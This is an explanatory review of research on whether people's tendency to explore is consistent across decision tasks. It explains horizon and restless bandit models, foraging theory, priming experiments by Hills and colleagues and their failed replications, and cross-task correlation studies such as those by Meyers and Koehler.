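# Whether people and animals have a general tendency to explore: consistency across decision tasks and what it implies for trained agents

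## How exploration is measured and what a correlation across tasks can show

In the study of decision-making, exploration means choosing an option for what the chooser can learn from it, while giving up some expected immediate reward. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on present knowledge. For example, someone deciding where to have dinner can go to their usual restaurant, which is reliably good, or try a new one nearby, which is probably a little worse. If the new one turns out to be better, they can go there for every later dinner, so trying it may be worth a mediocre meal. Trying it is worth less when fewer dinners remain, so someone who leaves town tomorrow has little reason to do it.

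People can calculate the best balance between exploring new options and using familiar ones only in very simple settings, and individuals strike that balance differently. Psychologists and biologists want to know whether these differences carry over across situations, so that a diner who keeps trying new restaurants also views more flats before signing a lease. One view is that a single search process underlies all exploration. Another is that each task calls up its own habits. It is also possible that a general tendency exists but single tasks measure it badly. The answer affects how strongly evidence from humans and animals supports the expectation that AI agents trained on many tasks will acquire a general drive to explore.

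Comparing a person's exploration in two tasks requires a score from each. Most laboratory studies use bandit tasks, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The participant chooses repeatedly among a few options and has to learn their average rewards by trying them. Three versions have become standard, and they define exploration slightly differently.

### The horizon task

Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the horizon task in 2014 to avoid a problem in earlier bandit tasks. People learn only about the options they choose, and they mostly choose options that pay well, so the option with the lowest estimated value eventually becomes the one they know least about. Someone who then picks it may want information or may have made a mistake, and the choice looks the same in both cases. According to Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex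 in directed, but not random, exploration*, this confound had confused research on the brain, where some teams defined exploration as seeking information and others as picking the low-value option.

The task consists of many short games with two slot machines. Each machine gives points that vary around its own mean, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The player does not know the means, which stay the same for the whole game. The program chooses which machine the player uses for the first four plays. In some games it assigns one play of one machine and three of the other, which gives the player unequal information about them, and in the rest it assigns two plays of each. The player then makes either one or six free choices, and knows in advance how many. What the player learns from the first free choice is useful only in games with six, where it can improve the other five.

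The main analysis covers only the first free choice, because reward and information become confounded again once players choose for themselves. In the unequal games, researchers count how often players pick the machine seen only once. In the equal games, where neither machine offers more information, they count how often players pick the one with the lower mean, which they treat as a sign of variability in choice. Researchers measure directed exploration, a preference for options players know less about, by how much the first count rises from the short horizon to the long one. They measure random exploration by the corresponding rise in the second count.

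Variability can be a strategy for exploring, because noise sometimes lifts a worse-looking option above the best-looking one, and the player learns something by trying it. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* describes this method as surprisingly effective, and close to optimal when the player applies it correctly.

The subtraction controls for habits that should show up at both horizons, such as liking unknown gambles for their own sake, avoiding them, or pressing keys carelessly. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* gives this reason for using the short horizon as a baseline. But a difference between two noisy scores is usually less reliable than either score alone.

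Researchers also fit a mathematical model to the choices. Written for the left-hand machine, the choice rule that Zajkowski and colleagues used is:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + A·ΔI + B) / σ))

Here ΔR is the estimated reward of the left machine minus that of the right. ΔI is +1 if the left machine is more informative, −1 if the right one is, and 0 in equal games. A is the information bonus, the number of points a player will give up to try the less familiar machine. B is a bias towards one side of the screen. σ is the decision noise, which divides all the other terms, so a larger σ brings every choice closer to 50/50. Directed exploration is A at the long horizon minus A at the short one, and random exploration is the same difference in σ.

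Suppose the left machine has paid 52, 60 and 56 points, an average of 56, and the right machine has paid 50 on its single play. Then ΔR is 6 and ΔI is −1. Take a player with no side bias who, at the short horizon, has an information bonus of 0 and decision noise of 6. The bracket is 6, which divided by 6 gives 1, so the player picks the right machine with probability 1 / (1 + e), about 27%. At the long horizon, the bonus rises to 9 and the noise to 8. The bracket becomes 6 − 9 = −3, which divided by 8 gives −0.375, and the probability rises to about 59%. The player's directed exploration is the 9-point increase in the bonus, and random exploration is the 2-point increase in the noise. In an equal game with the same 6-point gap, the bonus drops out, and the probability of picking the worse-looking machine rises only from 27% to 32%. The equal games therefore isolate the noise, while the count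 from the unequal games mixes the two. If only the bonus had risen, the probability in the unequal game would have reached 62%.

A, B and σ are fitted parameters, which a researcher estimates by finding the values that make a person's actual choices most probable. Two parameters can sometimes affect choices in the same way. Zajkowski and colleagues included in their model a player's starting guess about how well machines pay. A high starting guess makes the little-known machine look better, much as an information bonus would, so they could not fully separate the two within either horizon.

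Even so, their experiment gives a reason to treat directed and random exploration as different. They used magnetic pulses to inhibit the right frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. Compared with pulses to a control site at the top of the head, this lowered the information bonus at the long horizon by about 4.8 points but did not change decision noise.

### The restless bandit and the two-armed bandit

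Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, used a restless bandit, a task with four slot machines whose average payoffs drifted independently from trial to trial. In the usual settings, each mean moves a small step towards 50 on every trial and then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A player's knowledge of a machine therefore becomes less reliable while they play the others, so they always have a reason to check machines they haven't tried recently.

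To turn the choices into scores, researchers first need an account of what the player believes. They usually take a Kalman filter, a formula for tracking a moving quantity through noisy readings. After each payoff the estimate for the chosen machine moves part of the way towards what it just paid:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (payoff − old estimate)

K is the variance of the uncertainty about the machine's mean, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise in a single payoff. If the two variances are equal, K is one half, and a payoff of 60 on a machine with an estimate of 50 raises the estimate to 55. The uncertainty about that machine shrinks, while the uncertainty about the machines that weren't chosen keeps growing.

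A second formula turns beliefs into choices. The common one is the softmax rule with an uncertainty bonus:

P(machine j) = exp(w·E(j) + b·U(j)) / sum over all machines k of exp(w·E(k) + b·U(k))

E is a machine's estimated value, and U is the uncertainty about that value. The weight w sets how strongly value affects choice, and b measures directed exploration. When b is zero, the formula is the ordinary softmax rule, under which people still sometimes choose worse machines, more often when those machines are only slightly worse.

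Daw and colleagues fitted three rules to the choices of 14 people. The plain softmax rule fitted much better than a rule that usually picks the best machine and otherwise picks at random. Adding an uncertainty bonus did not improve the fit, because the best-fitting bonus was negligible. But 11 of the 14 said afterwards that they had occasionally tried the different machines to find out which was paying best. The result cannot rule out directed exploration, because the sample was small and value and uncertainty were entangled, a problem the horizon task was meant to avoid. For their brain scans, the team had to use a cruder measure, which counted any choice of a machine with less than the highest estimated value as exploratory. This included 1,515 of 4,161 decisions, and the measure cannot distinguish a deliberate check from a lapse of attention.

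Samuel Gershman's two-armed bandit separates the strategies by a different route. In the version that Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, describe, participants play 30 pairs of slot machines for ten choices each. A label marks every machine as safe, meaning that it always pays the same, or risky, meaning that its payoffs vary around a fixed mean. The instructions explain that the label gives no hint of how well a machine pays. The probability of choosing machine 1 is then

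P(machine 1) = Φ(w₁·V + w₂·RU + w₃·V/TU)

where Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. V is the difference in estimated value. RU, relative uncertainty, is the uncertainty about machine 1 minus the uncertainty about machine 2. TU, total uncertainty, combines the two as the square root of the sum of their squares.

The second term captures directed exploration, because it shifts choice towards the less certain machine whatever the values are. The third captures random exploration in a narrower sense than in the horizon task. It derives from Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one random guess about each option's value from its current beliefs and chooses the option with the highest guess. The guesses vary more when the agent knows less, so its choices do too. For example, if machine 1 looks 6 points better and the uncertainties are 3 and 4, total uncertainty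 is 5 and the third term is w₃ × 1.2. If both uncertainties double, the term falls to w₃ × 0.6, so the same difference in value has half the effect.

Researchers can test this using the machines' labels. Putting a risky machine against a safe one changes relative uncertainty, which should shift the choice curve sideways. Replacing two safe machines with two risky ones changes total uncertainty, which should flatten the curve. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras found both effects in 116 people, and neither manipulation reliably produced the effect expected of the other. They use "random exploration" only for the flattening, not for a person's overall level of noise. Fan, Gershman and Phelps used stable and drifting machines instead of safe and risky ones in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*. They call the part of choice that responds to the value difference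 alone "undirected exploration".

### One label that runs the wrong way

In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) gave the same people all three bandit tasks. They needed scores that meant the same thing in each task, so they chose directed exploration and a quantity they call value-guided exploration.

| Task as Witte and colleagues ran it | Set-up | Directed exploration | Value-guided exploration |
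|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon task | Two machines, 80 games, four forced choices and then one or six free ones | Weight on the less familiar machine, long horizon minus short | Weight on the value difference, long horizon minus short |
| Restless bandit | Four drifting machines, one run of 200 choices | Weight on uncertainty | Weight on estimated value |
| Two-armed bandit | Two machines, 30 rounds of ten choices, with neither, one or both drifting | Weight on the difference in uncertainty | Weight on the value difference |

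Value-guided exploration is the weight on estimated value, w in the softmax formula. The name is easy to misread because a person with a high score explores less in the ordinary sense. Their choices follow estimated value more closely, so they choose more consistently and try inferior options less often. If two machines are 6 points apart and equally uncertain, a player with a weight of 0.1 chooses the better one about 65% of the time, and a player with a weight of 0.3 chooses it about 86% of the time. A low weight is also hard to interpret. The player may be varying choices on purpose, but may equally have forgotten how many points the machines gave or stopped paying attention.

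Witte and colleagues later changed two of these scores. In the horizon task, they dropped the subtraction and used the long horizon alone, which brought it into line with the other tasks. In the two-armed bandit, they removed Gershman's third term because it nearly duplicated the value difference.

The way a formula is written can also change who counts as an explorer. In *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2020) add the uncertainty bonus to the value and then divide the total by a "temperature", which corresponds to σ in the horizon task, so their bonus is in points. The b in the softmax formula above is that bonus divided by the noise. If two people would each give up 9 points for the same information, but one has noise of 6 and the other has noise of 12, they have the same bonus in the first formula but b values of 1.5 and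 0.75 in the second.

### Counts and other tasks

Many studies measure exploration with a simple count instead of a model. The most common count in bandit tasks is the switch rate, the share of trials on which a person picks a different option from the one before. It requires no assumptions about what the person believes, but it doesn't distinguish between reasons for switching. In a restless bandit, for example, a player who leaves a machine because its payoffs have fallen and moves to the one that now looks best is exploiting, but the switch is counted the same way as one made to explore.

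Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, list six tasks outside the bandit family that pose the dilemma in other forms and recur in the debate over a general tendency. In patch foraging, a person harvests from a source that gradually runs down and decides when to leave for a fresh one, which takes time to reach. In the secretary problem, candidates appear one at a time, and the player must accept or reject each for good before seeing the next. Optional stopping tasks let people keep inspecting offers or gathering evidence, often for a fee, until they decide they have seen enough. In the sampling paradigm, participants draw from the options as often as they like without winning or losing anything, then make one choice that counts. On each trial of the observe-or-bet task, people either watch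 an outcome without earning from it or bet on it without seeing the result. In the alien game, players combine many separate features into products for imaginary alien customers and find out only how well each complete combination pays.

Most of these tasks are again scored by a count, such as the number of candidates seen, samples drawn or trials spent observing. Questionnaire scores are instead based on people's agreement with statements about seeking out new situations or reading the whole menu in a restaurant.

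### What a correlation measures

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely people's scores on one task are related to their scores on another. Suppose 200 people play a bandit task and a foraging task. If those who explore more than average in the first also do so in the second, and by a proportionate amount, r is close to 1. If how much a person explores in one task doesn't help predict how much they explore in the other, r is close to 0. If r is negative, people who score high on one task tend to score low on the other. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so an r of 0.5 corresponds to 25% and an r of 0.2 to 4%.

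The correlation coefficient r depends only on how people's scores in each task compare with one another, so adding ten exploratory choices to everyone's score in one task would not change it.

Correlations estimated from small samples are imprecise. If a study of 50 people finds a correlation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval, a standard range for where the true value may lie, runs from about −0.08 to 0.45, so the true correlation could be zero or negative. With the 678 people in Anvari and colleagues' study, the same correlation would have an interval from about 0.13 to 0.27.

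Researchers look at correlations within a task before they look across tasks. Test-retest reliability describes how well a measure preserves the differences between individuals when they repeat the same task later. Anvari and colleagues retested 254 of their participants after a month, and Witte and colleagues analysed 175 people who returned after six weeks. People often improve with practice, but a measure can still be reliable if the differences between them remain. For example, everyone might choose a little more steadily the second time while the steadiest people remain the steadiest. Witte and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a version of the reliability coefficient that is unaffected by a shift common to everyone, and they treated values above 0.75 as good. An unreliable score is unlikely to correlate with anything else, because noise in either measure pulls the observed correlation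 towards zero.

Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures meant to capture the same trait correlate with each other. There is no agreed threshold for it. Anvari and colleagues used 0.2, which they acknowledge is lenient, and added a test that can show a correlation to be smaller than 0.2. This test is useful because a failure to find a correlation may only mean that the sample was too small. A correlation is stronger evidence of a domain-general tendency, meaning one that appears across different kinds of tasks, when the tasks have less in common. Two bandit tasks share their slot machines, their key presses and much of the learning they require, so a correlation between them is weaker evidence than an equal correlation between a bandit task and patch foraging.

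With several tasks, researchers can look beyond pairs for a latent factor, an unobserved variable that they infer from what the measures have in common. They treat each score as a combination of the factor's influence, influences specific to the task, and error. A loading measures how strongly a score depends on the factor. If one factor is all that connects the tasks, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings, so two tasks with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 should have a correlation of 0.42. Researchers compare such predictions with the whole set of observed correlations. They also compare a model with one general factor against models with several factors or a separate one for each task. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones, Anvari and colleagues derived candidate models from one half of their data and tested them on the other half.

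Another reason Witte and colleagues prefer factors to single scores is that two parameters from the same task can trade off against each other in the fitting, which produces a correlation unrelated to the people being tested. A factor model can separate out this correlation and keep only what recurs across tasks.

However, researchers still have to interpret what a factor represents. If the same people choose steadily in three bandit tasks, they may have a lasting attitude to exploration, but a good memory for recent payoffs or greater effort would have the same effect. Witte and colleagues therefore gave their participants three working-memory tests alongside the bandit tasks, to see how far an exploration factor could be distinguished from a general ability to keep information in mind.

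## The case for one search process behind exploration in many domains

The same people might explore more than others in many different tasks because the brain uses a single mechanism for all of those tasks. The psychologist Thomas Hills and several colleagues propose that a mechanism that first helped animals search for food later came to control how people search their memories and look for solutions to problems.

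### From searching for food to searching for ideas

In *Exploration versus exploitation in space, mind, and society*, Hills, Todd and colleagues (2015) point out that many activities involve the same choice of when to give up on a source that is yielding less and less. An animal can stay at one berry bush or look for another, and someone listing animals from memory can try to think of more African ones or switch to Australian ones.

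Biologists have worked out when an ideal forager should leave. Suppose an animal gains an amount g(t) by staying in a patch for t seconds, with the gains slowing as the food runs out, and needs τ seconds to reach the next patch. Its average intake is g(t) / (t + τ), which is highest if it leaves when

g′(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

The left side is the patch's current yield per second, and the right side is the average yield per second, including travel time. If the total gain grows with the square root of the time spent in the patch, for instance, the best stay lasts exactly as long as the journey, so the animal should stay longer when patches are further apart. The same reasoning applies to someone solving word puzzles who has to wait between puzzles.

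Hills, Todd and Goldstone (2008), in *Search in External and Internal Spaces*, argue that spatial and mental search share an evolutionary origin, unlike the wings of birds and insects, which evolved separately to solve a similar problem. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, helps regulate foraging in species from nematode worms to mammals. In humans it also helps regulate attention and the pursuit of goals, and it plays a part in conditions that disrupt them, such as attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and Parkinson's disease. They infer that evolution adapted the older foraging mechanisms to control attention.

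*The Central Executive as a Search Process* (Hills, Todd and Goldstone, 2010) identifies this machinery with the central executive, the part of working memory that keeps goals in mind and directs attention. The paper proposes that it controls whether a person persists with the current subgoal or switches to another. Brief bursts of dopamine let new information into working memory, while a higher steady level dampens the bursts, making the current goal harder to displace. Noradrenaline, another chemical messenger, may work similarly. Since both act on large parts of the brain, they could make people more or less persistent in whatever they are doing.

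The 2010 paper includes a computer model of someone looking for words in a set of letters. The simulated person tests one string of letters after another. After each test, they drop the current subgoal with probability u, and when they do, they leave the whole letter set with probability 1/T. The chance of leaving after any one test is therefore

P(leave) = u / T, with T = 37.1 × 0.86ⁿ

where n is the number of words found so far. T shrinks as n grows, because a letter set that has already given up several words probably has fewer left. After four words, T is about 20. Someone with a u of 0.1 then has a 0.5% chance of leaving after each test, and someone with a u of 0.2 has a 1% chance, so the second person will typically leave after about half as many tests.

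In this model, u works as a general tendency to explore. Its baseline differs from person to person, and recent experience can shift it. People with a high u should leave early in every kind of search, so scores on different tasks should correlate across people. A task that raises u should also make people leave earlier in the next task, because u takes time to readjust. Psychologists call this effect priming.

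The two predictions are in some tension, because correlations require differences between people to last, while priming requires the setting u to change within minutes. If a short task could easily override people's usual settings, scores from different days might correlate only weakly even if one mechanism produced them all.

A shared mechanism also doesn't guarantee a shared level of exploration. Hills and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that evolution copied the mechanism into several independent systems. People could then decide when to move on in the same way in every domain, but with a separate threshold in each, so how readily someone leaves a berry bush would not help predict how readily they abandon an idea.

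### Priming a word search with a spatial search

Hills and colleagues tested both predictions in 2008 with 41 students at Indiana University. The students first looked for words in three sets of six letters, such as SULMPA, which contains "slap" and "plum". They could move on whenever they liked but then had to wait 15 seconds for the next set. They then spent five two-minute rounds steering an icon around a blank square on a screen, searching for hidden pixels that changed colour when the icon passed over them. The roughly 3,100 pixels were in four large patches for 19 students and in 624 tiny patches for the other 22. Finally, everyone returned to the letter sets and had to find 30 words.

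After finding a pixel, the students with large patches turned by 30 degrees on average, compared with about 20 in the other group. The sharper turns kept them near the remaining pixels. They then spent about 17 seconds longer on each letter set than they had before the spatial search, while the students with scattered pixels spent about 16 seconds less. The average changes in the two groups differed by 0.83 standard deviations (the effect size d). Neither the number of pixels found nor the number of keys pressed explained this difference.

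The experimenters would have taken carry-over in either direction as a sign of a link between the tasks, whether a student kept searching in the same way or rebounded from close searching into its opposite. This makes their hypothesis harder to refute, since only the absence of any effect would count against it.

Priming is evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism, but not that people who explore more in one also explore more in the other. The computer assigned students to the two conditions at random, and the spatial search could have shifted everyone in a group by the same amount, whatever their usual habits. The 2008 experiment tested individual differences separately and found that, after adjusting for condition, students who covered more of the screen also left letter sets sooner. This relationship accounted for about 12% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of roughly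 0.35, but with 41 people the 95% confidence interval runs from barely above zero to about 0.6.

Hills and colleagues repeated the priming experiment in 2010 with 67 students and a different random order of letter sets for each. Students spent an average of 86 seconds on a letter set after searching large patches and 70 seconds after searching scattered ones. Consecutive words also shared fewer pairs of neighbouring letters after the search in large patches, possibly because students kept altering the same string for longer and so ended up further from their last answer. But Hills and colleagues describe three ways people might generate words, which predict more similarity, less similarity or no change, so this result is weaker support than the difference in times.

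In a second experiment, 41 students could see all the pixels and only had to collect them. The two groups' movements differed even more than before, but the time they spent on letter sets did not differ significantly. Hills and colleagues conclude that steering in tight circles is not enough to cause priming, and that people have to be searching for something they can't see. But a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, so priming may have been weaker rather than absent.

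### Two attempts to find the effect again

Vera Mekern closely repeated the procedure for a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Exploitation and Exploration in Search* (2017), and got the opposite result. Among the 51 students in the analysis, those who had searched scattered pixels increased their time on each letter set by about 20 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds for those who had searched large patches.

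The spatial search also went differently, because this time the students with scattered pixels turned more after a find. If they were circling to finish off each tiny patch, they may have kept searching closely in the word task, which would make the result another case of priming. Mekern favours this reading but did not record the students' paths, so they may equally have been zigzagging. The procedure also had an extra step between the two searches, in which students stared at a cross for six minutes while a webcam recorded how often they blinked. Mekern suggests that this worked like a meditation exercise and made everyone more focused.

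In *Priming exploration across domains*, Anvari and Marchiori (2021) combined three studies and found that the average effect depends on how Mekern's result is interpreted. The average d is 0.64 (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.96) if the result counts as priming, and 0.26 (−0.06 to 0.58) if it counts against priming.

They then ran a much larger test as a registered report, which a journal accepts based on the study's plan, before anyone knows the results. Participants had 80 clicks in each of five 20-by-20 grids of tiles. In each grid, about 80 tiles were worth 100 points and the rest were worth nothing. The rewarded tiles formed three to five patches for some people and were scattered for others. Everyone looked for words in letter sets before and after the grids. The grid is a kind of bandit task with hundreds of options, and Hills and colleagues had predicted in 2010 that bandit tasks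 would produce priming too.

Anvari and Marchiori tested whether the effect was at least 0.36, the size that the 2008 experiment had only a 20% chance of detecting. Their final sample of 339 people was large enough for this test. The grids changed how closely people bunched their clicks (d = 1.38) but did not visibly affect the word task. The time per letter set fell by 33 seconds in the clustered group and 32 seconds in the scattered group. The difference between the groups had a d of −0.02, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.20, and a formal test rejected effects of 0.36 or more. Priming may therefore exist in this setting, but only as a small effect.

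The same data provide a larger test of the individual differences that the 2008 experiment reported. If people have a general level of exploration, those who spread their clicks widely should also leave letter sets early, so click spread and time per letter set should be negatively correlated. The correlation was 0.04 for letter sets before the grids and 0.08 for those after, and neither differed reliably from zero. The first figure is more useful because the grids can't have influenced what people did before seeing them. Both figures pool the two groups, and the type of grid accounts for about a third of the variation in how widely people clicked. Pooling them would shrink a real correlation by about a fifth, which is too little to hide a substantial one. Time on a letter set also depends on how quickly someone finds words, so it is not a pure measure of exploration.

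Anvari and Marchiori do not rule out a general search process. It might exist without responding to priming, or it might readjust so quickly to a new task that nothing carries over. The effect might also depend on features of the original task that theirs lacked. In the earlier experiments, reaching a distant part of the screen took time, while in the grid participants could click a distant cell as quickly as an adjacent one. They also dropped the 15-second wait between letter sets, reasoning that this would affect both groups equally. It would, but without the wait, moving on took little time in either task, whereas the theory is about when leaving is worth the delay. Priming might also require an even stronger manipulation, though they consider this the least likely explanation.

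One exploratory analysis did match the 2010 findings, with consecutive words slightly less alike in the clustered group. Anvari and Marchiori ran many such analyses, so one positive result could easily be chance. A large study with a plan fixed in advance deserves more weight than two small ones from a single team, and this one makes broad priming between search tasks unlikely. Priming might still occur when leaving carries a penalty in both tasks.

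### Age and attention

Another test for a common mechanism is whether something that affects search in space also affects search in memory. *Foraging across the life span* (Mata, Wilke and Czienskowski, 2013) tested this with ageing. In one task people fished in a series of virtual ponds, and in the other they looked for words in jumbled letters. The study measured how long people stayed after their last catch or word before moving on. At any given moment, adults of around 70 were about 9% less likely than adults in their twenties to leave a pond and about 13% less likely to leave a puzzle.

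This fits a shared mechanism that changes with age, although older people might also stay longer because they think and move more slowly. The study can't show whether individuals are consistent, because different people did the two tasks. If the same people had done both, age alone could still have produced a correlation. In a sample of mixed ages, people who stayed longer in one task would tend to be older and so to stay longer in the other, even if people of the same age showed no consistency.

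Van den Driessche, Chevrier and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Attentional Skills predict increased exploratory foraging patterns*, tested 87 children, aged 8 to 11, on both visual search and memory search. The children had two minutes each to cross out drawings of bells on a crowded sheet and to name as many animals as they could. The researchers measured the distance between each crossed-out bell and the next, and used a language model to estimate how far apart consecutive animals were in meaning. Teachers rated the children's inattention and hyperactivity on a questionnaire for ADHD symptoms, though the children had not been selected for a diagnosis.

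Children with higher inattention ratings made more long jumps in both tasks. They found just as many bells as the others and named more animals. After controlling for the ratings, the researchers found no significant relationship between long jumps on paper and long jumps in memory. Inattention may therefore influence both searches, but there was no sign of a further individual tendency shared between them. The test was not sensitive, because the sample was small and the score for the animal task used only the most extreme jumps.

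### The brain, dopamine and genes

If one mechanism controls exploration, similar brain areas should be active when people explore in different tasks. *Meta-Analysis Reveals That Explore-Exploit Decisions are Dissociable* (Sazhin, Dachs and Smith, 2025) combined 23 brain-imaging studies with a total of 602 participants. Thirteen studies used bandit tasks, and the rest used foraging and a few other tasks. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex were more active when people explored than when they exploited.

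But overall, activity during exploration and exploitation was more alike than different, and it varied with the type of task. The prefrontal area is active in many other tasks that require mental control, so its activity may reflect the effort of a difficult choice. These results offer some support for shared machinery, but they are group averages, so they can't show whether a person whose brain responds strongly to exploration in one task also responds strongly in another.

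Studies of dopamine test the proposed chemistry more directly. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* reports that the drug L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, weakened the brain's signals of overall uncertainty in the insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. *Dopamine, Locus of Control, and the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* reports that tolcapone, a drug that slows the breakdown of dopamine, increased uncertainty-driven exploration in people who tend to believe that outside forces control their lives.

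That increase fits poorly with the original theory, in which Hills and colleagues (2008) linked more dopamine to exploitation and less to exploration. Mekern notes that much other research also links high dopamine to exploration. Hills has suggested that both very low and very high levels could lead people to search widely, but a theory that allows for effects in both directions is hard to test. Mekern looked for this U-shaped relationship by using the webcam recordings to measure blink rate, an indirect sign of dopamine activity, and found no relationship between blink rate and either kind of search.

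Genes could in principle provide evidence that each person has a level of exploration shared across tasks, because people keep the same variants in every task. The COMT gene affects how quickly the brain breaks down dopamine. The tolcapone experiment did not replicate an earlier finding, from the same research group, that people with two copies of the gene's "Met" variant explore more. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras linked dopamine-related genes to both directed and random exploration, but only within a single bandit task. A gene would support a shared individual level only if the same variant went with more exploration in several different tasks.

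### A foraging rule in bandit tasks

The most recent support for a common mechanism comes from Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026), in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*. They tested whether standard bandit models or foraging models better fit people's choices in a restless bandit task. Standard bandit models assume that people estimate the value of every option and compare them. In foraging models, an animal tracks only the value of the option it is exploiting and leaves when that value falls below a threshold. The comparison rule should have had the advantage in this task.

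In the first experiment, 258 people chose repeatedly between two decks of cards. Aces earned a point, twos earned nothing, and the proportion of aces in each deck drifted over time. If people compare the decks, they should be more likely to switch when the other deck is good. For 118 of 254 people, the value of the deck they had just chosen predicted whether they would stay with it. The value of the other deck had the expected effect in only 11 people, and only three used both values in the way that comparing the decks requires. People also switched less when both decks were good, as expected if they leave a deck only when it has become poor.

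Zid and colleagues then built a foraging model with one running estimate, V. After each card, V moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward, whereas in a Kalman filter the fraction can change. The simulated player leaves the deck when V drops below the threshold. Suppose V is 0.8 and the fraction is one half. Drawing a two, which counts as a reward of 0, lowers V to 0.4, and drawing another lowers it to 0.2. A player with a threshold of 0.5 leaves after the first card, and one with a threshold of 0.3 leaves after the second. This model fitted people's choices better than standard reinforcement-learning models in all five experiments. Simulated players that compared the decks earned more, so the task itself did not reward people for choosing this way.

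The result supports the idea that people decide when to leave a slot machine much as a forager decides when to leave a patch, which is evidence for a shared mechanism, at least for the average person. In this model, how readily someone explores depends largely on their threshold, and a person's threshold can differ between tasks. Someone who abandons a deck of cards at the first disappointment might still stay with a word puzzle long after finding their last answer. To test whether thresholds are consistent, researchers have to compare the same people across several tasks.

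## The case that exploration tendencies are specific to tasks

Researchers who think exploration tendencies are specific to tasks accept that there are lasting differences in how much individuals explore, but they doubt that these differences carry over from one task to another. On this view, someone who switches between slot machines more than most people will probably still do so next month, but knowing this would not help predict how many candidates they would interview before hiring one.

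If exploration tendencies are specific to tasks, people's scores should correlate highly when they repeat a task and close to zero between different tasks. Low correlations between tasks are weak evidence for this view unless the same people's scores are consistent from one round of a task to the next.

### Three tasks in two versions

In *Foraging, exploration, or search*, von Helversen, Mata and colleagues (2018) gave 261 people a short and a long version of each of three tasks. In a fishing task, the exploration score was the number of ponds people visited. In a form of the secretary problem, the score was the average share of candidates they looked at before accepting one. The third task was a bandit with five options whose average payoffs stayed fixed within each block, and the score was how often people switched options.

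People behaved consistently within each task. *Self-guided transitions and creative idea search* (Koutstaal, 2025), which reviews the study, reports correlations between the short and long versions of 0.95 for the bandit, 0.82 for fishing and 0.62 for the secretary problem. These correlations show that the scores were not mostly noise, but they don't show how long the differences between people last, because people may have repeated in one version what they had done in the other.

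A model with one general factor behind all three tasks did not fit the data. The best model gave each task its own factor and allowed the factors to correlate. A general tendency to explore should make those correlations positive, but Koutstaal describes modest negative links between the bandit and each of the other two tasks. People who switched more between slot machines tended to visit slightly fewer ponds and to consider slightly fewer candidates. According to Anvari and colleagues, the negative link with fishing appeared only after von Helversen and colleagues removed people with extreme scores. The study is therefore better evidence that a positive link was missing than that people who explore more in one task explore less in another.

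### Adapting to each task

In *Individual differences in exploring versus exploiting and links to delay discounting*, Meyers and Koehler (2021) began a series of online studies with two tasks. In the secretary problem, participants chose among 40 candidates and learned only how each one ranked against those already seen. Their exploration score was the number of candidates they rejected. In the observe-or-bet task, a machine lit up red or blue on each of 40 trials, favouring one colour. The exploration score was the number of trials participants spent watching instead of betting.

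In a pilot study of 200 people, scores on the secretary problem and the observe-or-bet task had a correlation of −0.08. But more than a fifth of the participants hired the first candidate, who always ranks first among those seen so far. Many of them had probably misunderstood the task or were rushing through it for the payment. In Study 1, Meyers and Koehler therefore added questions to check that people understood the instructions, and excluded those who kept failing them. Among the nearly 150 people who remained, the correlation between the tasks was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.30. Choices within each task were more consistent. Two rounds of the secretary problem correlated at 0.71, and the observe-or-bet task had a reliability of 0.83 when Meyers and Koehler compared odd and even trials. The two tasks may therefore share a little, but far less than two rounds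 of the same task do.

Study 2 added the sampling paradigm and a card search, in which people chose on each turn between drawing a new card and collecting the points on a card they had already turned over. Each participant did two of the four tasks, and the best performers could win a bonus.

| Pair of tasks in Study 2 | Correlation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary problem and sampling paradigm | 0.29 | 59 |
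| Secretary problem and observe-or-bet | −0.02 | 71 |
| Secretary problem and card search | −0.11 | 61 |
| Observe-or-bet and card search | −0.20 | 61 |
| Sampling paradigm and card search | −0.23 | 52 |
| Observe-or-bet and sampling paradigm | −0.33 | 56 |

Only the correlations of 0.29 and −0.33 differed significantly from zero. Two of the four scores were also very unreliable this time. The correlation between two rounds was only 0.20 for observe-or-bet and 0.04 for the card search, compared with 0.78 for the sampling paradigm and 0.46 for the secretary problem. The three correlations involving the card search therefore provide almost no evidence about a general tendency to explore.

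Study 4 returned to the secretary problem and the sampling paradigm, with four rounds of each. Both scores were now highly consistent across rounds, and the correlation between them among 162 people was 0.24, with an interval from about 0.09 to 0.38. This is the best evidence in the series that the tasks share something, because the link had appeared before and the scores were reliable. Even so, one score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

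Meyers and Koehler conclude that people adapt to their environment, and that this overrides any general preference for exploring. In the secretary problem, a good plan is to reject a large batch of candidates regardless of rank, then hire the next one who beats them all. In observe-or-bet, a good plan is to watch until one colour is clearly more common. How much someone explores may therefore depend mostly on which plan they find and how well they follow it.

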